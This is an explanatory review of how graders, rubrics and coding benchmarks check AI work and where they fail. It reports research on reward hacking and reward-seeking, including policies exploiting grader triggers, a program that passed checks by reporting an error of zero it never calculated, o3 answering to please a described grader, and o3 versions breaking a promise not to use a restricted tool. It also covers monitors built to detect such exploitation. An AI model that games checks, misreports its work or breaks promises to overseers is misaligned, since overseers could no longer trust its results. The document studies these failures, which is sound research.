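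*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that looks for such gaps in two steps. One model describes in plain English what the specification guarantees, without seeing the original requirement. Another model, the judge, compares this description with the requirement, without seeing the specification. In the sorting example, an accurate description would mention that the output is in increasing order but not that it keeps the original items, so the judge could notice the omission.

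The first model does not see the requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is likely to assume that the specification describes sorting. In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification contained a wrong index. The first model wrote that the result contained every element except the last. The judge only had to compare two English sentences to find the error.

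### Why the test needs harmless rewrites

To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues needed specifications they knew to be faithful and others they knew to be faulty. The usual way to get faulty ones is to introduce errors into good ones, for example by changing a number or negating a statement. But if all the faithful specifications are unedited originals, a model can identify them by how natural they look, without understanding what they mean.

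The researchers therefore also rewrote specifications without changing their meaning, for example by adding "and true" or a double negation. These controls count as faithful, so a judge that rejects everything unusual will get them wrong. Of the 3,234 cases in total, 1,854 are faithful, and 1,029 of those are controls. For two of the four formal languages, a proof tool confirmed that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. For the other two, the rewrites follow rules of logic that hold for any statement.

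The table gives results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Each score averages the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of faulty ones rejected.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares the requirement with the specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
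| Blind description, but the judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind description only | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The fairest comparison is with the second row, because the judge in the two-step method also had that list. Adding the blind description raised the score by 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly because the judge accepted more of the faithful specifications. For Lean, however, the judge caught 88.4% of the faulty ones with the description and 95.9% without it. That would be a bad tradeoff where a missed fault is dangerous.

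When the first model could also see the requirement, the share of faulty specifications that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

The advantage almost disappeared with a stronger judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 92.2 and 95.6 when it compared the two texts directly with the list, and adding a blind description changed its scores by less than a point. The same addition raised the Lean score of a weaker judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 55.2 to 82.2. These tests used the version in which the judge also sees the specification, so the fully blind version might still help a strong judge a little.

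Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. In the Isabelle set, 92% of the faulty specifications state the opposite of the original. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Mathesis*, which used specifications written by models and labelled by people. In that study, translating back did worse than direct comparison, with an F1 of 0.65 compared with 0.85.

A similar test could expose some faults in programs that models write from rubrics. For example, a blind description of GPT-5.5's cogency function would show that it only counts and matches words. AutoIF's filters include a similar step. But claimcheck was tested only on short specifications with exact meanings, and a judge would find it harder to decide whether two descriptions of "clear" or "helpful" match.

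### Running known good and bad outputs

One can also test a finished check on outputs whose correct verdicts are known. For example, a check against recommending penicillins should fail a reply that recommends Augmentin and pass one that mentions amoxicillin only to rule it out. A wrong verdict on either reply indicates a bug in the check.

However, a clean result on a small set is weak evidence. A check that is wrong on 5% of outputs has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of judging 60 random outputs without a mistake. Outputs chosen to be difficult can reveal more, but only about faults that the person choosing them thought of.

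*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that even checks written entirely in code need this kind of testing. In its 23 tasks, coding agents either repair scientific software that no longer runs or build an engineering or business program from a specification, and hidden programs grade the results. While building and auditing these graders, the researchers found 28 defects. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.

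Testing a grader on the researchers' own reference solution, the obvious known good output, can miss serious errors. If the expected answers came from that solution, it will pass even when it is wrong. This happened with a program for controlling industrial machines, where the reference solution responded one step too late, contradicting an example in the specification. The researchers discovered the error only when three models produced identical logs that were one step ahead of the reference. They recommend working out some expected answers by hand.

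They also solved every case with the method the specification prescribes and measured the remaining error. For four of the tests, the grader required more precision than the method could achieve.

Another warning sign is several models agreeing on an answer that differs from the reference. In one case, three models calculated identical foreign-currency amounts that differed from the expected ones because the reference had applied a factor that the specification never mentioned. Agreement doesn't prove the models are right, though. In another case, four programs agreed on a different area for a shape than the reference answer, which was correct. The grader and the program that generated the test had measured area in different ways.

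The two false positives had different causes. One grader gave full marks for solving at least 90% of the cases, so an agent could pass with 12 of 13 circuits right and one provably wrong. The other graded simulations of fluid flow. After the researchers renamed one of its outputs, a 134-line program passed every check without simulating anything. It evaluated formulas printed in the specification and reported an error measure of zero without calculating it. The grader used that reported value when it should have calculated the error measure from the results.

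False negatives aren't necessarily 12 times as common as false positives, because researchers have a reason to inspect the grader when a strong model fails an apparently manageable task but may never inspect it when the model passes. Liu, Dai and colleagues had previously presented the fluid results as evidence that models had written real simulations, but withdrew that claim after the audit.

### Faults in the rubric itself

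None of these methods can detect a quality that is missing from the rubric. Suppose a rubric for valuing a company covers the formulas, the sources and the layout, but not whether the forecast growth is plausible. Two bankers could agree with the grader on every criterion even if the valuation were absurd. Translating the checks back into criteria would reproduce the same incomplete list, and testing them on known good and bad outputs would not expose the omission if people had used that list to label the outputs.

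Finding such a gap requires judging the work against the original request. Rosset and colleagues did this by having people judge whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, in addition to how well it had carried out the steps.

The same comparison can reveal criteria that don't belong in a rubric. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers. An early rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent found what the user wanted but scored 5 out of 9 and failed, which could happen even if the grader applied the rubric correctly. With a rubric limited to the request, the agent scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

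Disagreement about the overall result doesn't show whether the rubric or the grader is at fault, so someone has to examine individual cases. In another task, a user wanted to compare two shops' delivery options for a car part, and the agent also put the part in the shopping cart. The rubric had no criterion about this because the grader had written it from the request, before seeing what the agent did. The Universal Verifier now searches separately for lasting changes that the user didn't request. This covers one type of omission, which the researchers already knew to expect.

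## What happens when a model is trained hard against the checks?

Suppose 2% of a policy's answers contain a phrase that makes the grader pass them, whether or not they are correct. If 60% of the answers are wrong, the phrase raises the pass rate by about 1.2 percentage points, which hardly matters in a one-off evaluation. It matters much more in training, which reinforces whatever the grader rewards. If the policy generates a group of 16 answers to each question, about 28% of the groups contain the phrase at least once, and a wrong answer with the phrase gets the same reward as a right one. GRPO makes such answers more likely, so the phrase spreads and the unchanged grader makes more mistakes.

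### Random errors and exploitable errors

A policy can learn to cause an error only if the error depends on something in its answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors systematic. Random errors, by contrast, are equally likely whatever the answer contains. They shrink the average difference in reward between correct and incorrect answers:

difference = 1 − share of incorrect answers passed − share of correct answers failed

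If a pass/fail grader fails 20% of correct answers and passes 20% of incorrect ones, correct answers earn an average reward of 0.8 and incorrect ones 0.2. The difference in reward is 0.6 instead of 1, so the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, though they can also lower the final accuracy.

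Egashira and colleagues trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately added errors to an otherwise perfect grader. Without the errors, accuracy reached 85.6%. It levelled off at 64.3% when the grader also passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The effects differed because of what the policy learned to write along with each word. It opened with "Certainly" and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but with "python" it wrote code without running it and then gave an arbitrary number.

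A policy will sooner find a trigger that fools the grader if it already produces the trigger occasionally and if the trigger scores much higher than an honest attempt. The policy never exploited a word that fooled the grader only half the time. Marking correct answers wrong did less harm. When the grader failed correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader.

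*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that these errors were artificial, whereas deployed graders have errors of their own. But policies exploit those too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a model grader that tended to pass answers with stock openings. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".

### Undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this develops when the grader applies a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and, separately, on science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and another with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 used the same rubrics to grade the answers that the model being trained gave to 300 test questions. The panel's grades did not affect training.

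Their "exploitation rate" looks only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader passes now but failed 25 steps earlier on the same question:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria, worth 5, 3 and 2 points. All three panel members reject the 3-point criterion, and only one rejects the 2-point criterion. The rate is 3/10, or 30%, because a rejection counts only if it is unanimous. This requirement makes the estimate conservative.

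With GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies (14 and 32 billion parameters) showed about the same rise in medicine with GPT-4o-mini, so the problem isn't confined to the smallest policy.

The rate can rise because the policy is getting better at fooling the grader, or because real progress has slowed and fewer of the new credits are deserved. In these runs, though, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept climbing after the panel's reward had levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, which wasn't part of the training, show the same divergence. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 21.4% to 29.3% in 200 steps and then slipped to 27.7%, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 31.6%.

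GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each of the 53,447 undeserved credits, and the researchers grouped the diagnoses into three recurring errors. The table illustrates them with the patient who has strep throat and a penicillin allergy.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Asks how severe the last reaction was and when it happened." | Asks only how severe it was |
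| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | "States that amoxicillin is a penicillin." | "Avoid amoxicillin." |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Advises finishing the course even if the symptoms disappear." | "Take the tablets as directed." |

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Splitting compound criteria would probably prevent many of the errors in the first row. Preventing the rest requires a stricter grader.

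*MetaRubric* (2026) points out that a policy that keeps getting credit for generic statements can learn to write them instead of the specific information the rubric requires.

### What the rubric leaves unpunished

Even a strong grader can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. The medical run with GPT-OSS-120B is the one in which the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but the original model on 78.4% without it. Ratings from 1 to 7, also given without the rubric, show where the answers got worse:

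| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The judges' prompt, however, defined these qualities, including conciseness, and instructed them to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. That favours the original model's short answers, so the prompt may account for part of the reversal. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24 and, without the rubric, the judges preferred the original model in 57% of comparisons with a clear winner.

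Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward adding things far more than they penalize faults. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize faults, such as false statements or invented details, carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead someone.

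Training raised the share of presence criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers such as advice to see a doctor, which a policy can add to almost any answer. As answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they also contained more false claims, but false claims didn't make up a larger share of all claims. Errors therefore seem to have increased mainly because the answers made more claims.

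Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, which don't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. They suggest testing this by changing the weights or adding criteria about faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes a similar decline to the aggregation instead, because a weighted sum lets minor criteria compensate for critical ones. Two other limits are that each setting had only one training run and that the panel consists of models. Its members match experts' verdicts on individual criteria about as well as experts match one another, but they may miss the same problems as the graders they check.

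A rubric can also reward a fault directly. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests model-written rubrics on questions that the available evidence can't settle, where the honest response is to admit this. Under one of these rubrics, an answer that gave a probability of exactly 0.0% scored 64 points higher than the honest answer.

### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a policy started to exploit its grader, or which of the grader's biases it found. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setup in which both are known. They compute the reward as

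reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The clean score comes from a model that applies the rubric. The bonus is 1 if another model finds a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The four features are specific words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and on HealthBench, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature while the clean score stalled or fell. They define the onset as the first step at which the reward has clearly diverged from the clean score and the feature is common among high-scoring answers.

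The table compares the onset with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio above 1 means good answers were more likely than bad ones to contain the feature.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
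| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy was slower to exploit features that good answers tended to lack, perhaps because the clean score initially favored answers without them, but the delay didn't reduce the damage. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

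Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the onset in a training log. It can read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses the shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 to 70 steps for Claude Code, a general coding agent, depending on the model it used.

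Simpler monitors, which examined the policy's reasoning one step at a time, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Self-praise in one answer may look harmless, and it becomes suspicious only when it starts to appear everywhere. But all six logs contained exploitation of a single planted feature, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would separate several biases at once.

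### How much the remedies help

In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, switching from GPT-4o-mini to a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced undeserved credit and shrank the drop in overall quality from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine and from about 1.7 to 0.3 in science. It didn't eliminate the drop, because the rubrics still left out the same faults. GPT-OSS-120B also costs substantially more to run.

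Another option is to stop training before the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for this, the "self-internalization gap", that needs no other model. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sample ten answers per question, and measure how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

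The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, at about the time the panel's reward peaked.

The gap accurately signaled when to stop, but there was little to gain from using it. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while stopping when the training reward was highest, near the end of training, reduced it by between 0.45% and 1.81%. The gap also doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. With GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, although the judges without the rubric preferred the original model.

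*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step. All the answers to a question are still scored on the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If every criterion has a 50% chance of staying in, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore pushes less steadily towards answers that depend on one trick. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

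They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger grader that costs 20 times as much, scored the trained models on HealthBench-Hard and on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria left out | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
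|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the peaks but slowed the decline that followed. By step 600, the ResearchQA score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria left out. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a far better model than dropout produced late in training, so dropout is mainly useful when nobody can tell where the peak is. Leaving out 60% of the criteria was slightly worse on HealthBench-Hard than leaving out none.

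Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the scores further. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded by written rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropout protects qualities that no rubric mentions.

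*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricArmor, a method for finding missing criteria before training starts. One model tries to write an answer that passes every criterion despite a serious defect. If the answer passes and another model confirms the defect, the rubric is revised to catch it. In one example, the rubric checked only whether the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks.

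The revised rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy across nine test sets at identifying the better of two answers, compared with 70.1% for unrevised rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Describing possible defects without writing an answer that contained them gave 71.7%.

Policies trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with revised rubrics, but only to 30.2% with unrevised ones. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking, because they didn't measure hacking during training. The method can't repair a defect that its models don't detect. Revising the criteria during training has the advantage of responding to tricks the policy has actually found.

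### Learning to please the grader

Self-praise and needless disclaimers exploit particular flaws, but a capable model might learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. In one of the paper's tests, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

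*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same researchers' work, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can reward hack without considering the grader, for example by skipping difficult software tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model, however, may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to earn a reward.

Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want, because both act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of each model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty while leadership wanted the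 task finished. The more the copies' behavior differs in the direction their graders reward, the more reward-seeking the model is.

They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
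|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The late version broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the main change was that this rate fell to 9% once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The rate fell even though the documents described the leadership as wanting the task done.

Training a model to hack its rewards can strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preferences. In a test of coding style, an ordinary version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less. All these results come from tests of coding and honesty. The o3 versions had no safety training, so their results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

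Better checks might not remove reward-seeking. A policy that seeks reward by correctly predicting a perfect grader's verdicts gets the same reward as one that pursues the developers' goals, so training has nothing to penalize. The two would behave differently only where there is no grader, or where the grader has a flaw that the reward-seeking policy has detected.

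## What happened when "good code" was turned into tests?

Software should be an easy case for executable checks, because a program can run a solution and test its behavior. But the maintainers who look after a software project still read proposed changes before merging them into the project, to judge whether each change solves the problem, is readable, fits in with the surrounding code and leaves everything else working. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly tried to turn this judgment into checks.

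### From "resolves the issue" to a set of tests

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, checks whether a code change resolves a reported issue, which is a narrower question than whether a maintainer would merge it. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs an issue, such as a bug report, with the change the project accepted as the fix. An AI agent gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change, or patch.

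Two sets of tests then determine whether the patch is correct, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed correctly. The other passes both before and after the fix, so failing one of these tests means the patch has broken something. The agent can't see the tests, and its patch has to pass them all.

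The tests for the fix come from the accepted change. Its developers wrote them to check their own solution, so the tests can reject other correct ones. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove these faults by having software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each. It kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to report their models' progress.

### Tests that reject correct work

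By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark, so it audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

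The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that were too narrow, requiring one particular implementation. One issue reported that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, ignored type hints in the code. The accepted fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which the issue never mentions. A patch that makes pyreverse read type hints correctly but calls its function something else fails before the tests examine any diagram.

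In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, because they checked for things the description didn't ask for. One problem describes a function, `nthroot_mod`, that finds the solutions of *x*ⁿ = *a* modulo *p* but misses the solution 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The accepted change fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two.

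The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set. Tests that reject correct solutions are probably rarer among the remaining 362 problems, since o3 solved those consistently. But those problems could contain tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures is unlikely to find.

Flawed tests also change what a high score means. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a parameter named `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly require. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the accepted fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so those problems had evidently been in their training data.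 A test that requires an unstated name favours a model that remembers the original change over one that solves the problem without having seen it. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI has since retracted that recommendation. SWE-Bench Pro has longer tasks, but its builders also drew them automatically from the history of existing projects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious, and these went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents that could run the code assessed the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, with 200 judged broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the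 benchmark is broken.

This audit also found tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%, so the agents may be worse at noticing what a test leaves out. The other flaws were overly strict tests, descriptions that omit requirements and descriptions that mislead.

Frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes more than 80% of all tasks must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them by submitting incomplete fixes, guessing the unstated requirements or reproducing the memorized original change.

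### Patches that pass but nobody would merge

In March 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to merge each patch or request changes, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it.

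Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had really merged. They would have merged only 68% of these. METR used this figure to correct for the noise:

corrected merge rate = share of patches that maintainers would merge ÷ 0.68

If a model's patches passed the tests for 60% of the issues and maintainers would merge them for 27%, the corrected merge rate would be about 40%, or 20 points below the test score. The actual gap averaged 24 points with the correction and 35 without it. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

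The correction is rough because the 68% is based on only 47 patches, giving it a margin of error of about 13 points either way. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The corrected rate in the example could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 49%, still well below 60%. The results were very similar when METR used a more lenient standard, which counted any patch that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

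Some of the rejected patches had poor code quality, which SWE-bench's tests were never meant to measure. For example, they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, so the tests had given false positives even at judging whether the issue was resolved. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than Anthropic's models did.

The gap was 18 points for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, 23 for the documentation tool Sphinx and 43 for the testing tool pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so its larger gap might be due to weaker tests or just a stricter reviewer.

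METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write mergeable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after reading a maintainer's comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and newer models may also do better. The conditions weren't fully realistic, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automated checks and might have recognized some of the merged patches.

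The study mostly assumed that the tests never reject a mergeable patch. METR checked this assumption on the 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's much higher figure comes from problems it selected because a model kept failing them, so the two results are compatible.

### Choosing a check for each criterion

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tries to measure mergeability directly. It comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers created 150 tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The maintainers wrote down what would make them accept or refuse a patch, and matched each criterion to a suitable kind of check.

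| What the maintainer wants | Check | The patch passes if |
|---|---|---|
| It solves the problem. | Hidden tests | All the tests pass. |
| It solves a problem that allows many designs. | Hidden tests that a model adapts to the patch | All the adapted tests pass. |
| It breaks nothing and follows the formatting rules. | A command, such as the one that builds the project | The command finishes without an error. |
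| It includes useful tests of its own. | Those tests, run on the old code | The tests fail. |
| It changes only what it needs to. | Limits on which files and how many lines may change, sometimes with a model's review of where the changes are | The patch stays within the limits. |
| It is readable and follows the project's conventions. | A model that reads the patch with written instructions | The model's score reaches a threshold. |

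The agent's own tests must fail on the old code because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. Like a property test, this check doesn't need a reference answer. But a useless test can also satisfy it. If the task is to add a new function, any test that calls it will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test never checks its return value.

Adapting the tests addresses the problem with `get_annotation`. If an agent names its function `read_type_hints`, a model changes the name in the test to match, and the test then runs as ordinary code. The verdict still comes from a program, but it now also depends on the model's edit, and an edit that changes too much could make a wrong solution pass.

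The maintainers mark some criteria as blocking, including correctness and sometimes speed or scope. A patch that meets every blocking criterion gets a weighted score, and any other patch gets zero.

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass the rubric with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, and Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the rubric if that solution fails. A solution that differed only in a function name would have exposed the fault in the pyreverse test. RubricArmor automates only the first check, the search for bad solutions that pass.

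Authors also write four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores spread out between 0 and 100%. Other engineers and a Cognition researcher then review every task.

### Quality or one maintainer's taste?

Lu and colleagues describe a task from a C++ project whose code prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. It then has to use the function for every such warning. Some warnings have several lines, and a blocking criterion requires all of them to go through the function:

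```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to standard error:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so you can't distinguish them by testing the output. Lu and colleagues object to the second because it assumes `LOG_WARNING` will always write to standard error. If a developer later changes the function to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

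The criterion prevents a specific fault that any engineer could predict from the code, so it is more than a matter of taste. Making it blocking is harder to justify. The description asks for the function "in every instance" of a warning, and an agent could reasonably think it had complied, since only the first line carries the prefix. A maintainer who noticed the problem would probably ask for a correction that takes a few minutes, but the benchmark gives the patch zero, the same score as one that doesn't compile.

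Another maintainer might have given the criterion a few points instead of making it blocking. The reviewers in METR's study would have refused about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so one person's decision to block a patch is weak evidence of a shared standard. Other maintainers of the same project could test this directly by sorting the criteria into blocking and non-blocking without seeing the author's choices. Cognition's reviewers discuss the criteria with the author, which may improve the criteria but doesn't measure independent agreement.

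Such decisions can change which model looks best. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports results from another coding benchmark with and without its criteria for taste and design. GPT-5.5 solved more tasks than Claude Opus 4.8 without those criteria (56.8% to 39.8%) but fewer with them (15.9% to 25.0%).

### How far to trust the scores

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes far fewer grading mistakes than earlier benchmarks, but the figures are Cognition's own and not entirely clear. The announcement gives 81% in one place as the reduction in false positives compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as the reduction in all misclassifications compared with "other leading benchmarks". These claims differ because a benchmark could cut false positives by being so strict that it rejected many more good patches.

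Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, since its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the company's own coding model partly by its score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists scores for that version on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page, but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. This avoids the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing the checks as OpenAI did with SWE-bench.

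Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project accepted, because reviewers often found subtle errors in the original. In one case, an auditing agent found a security hole. SWE-bench, by contrast, treated the accepted change as correct by definition.

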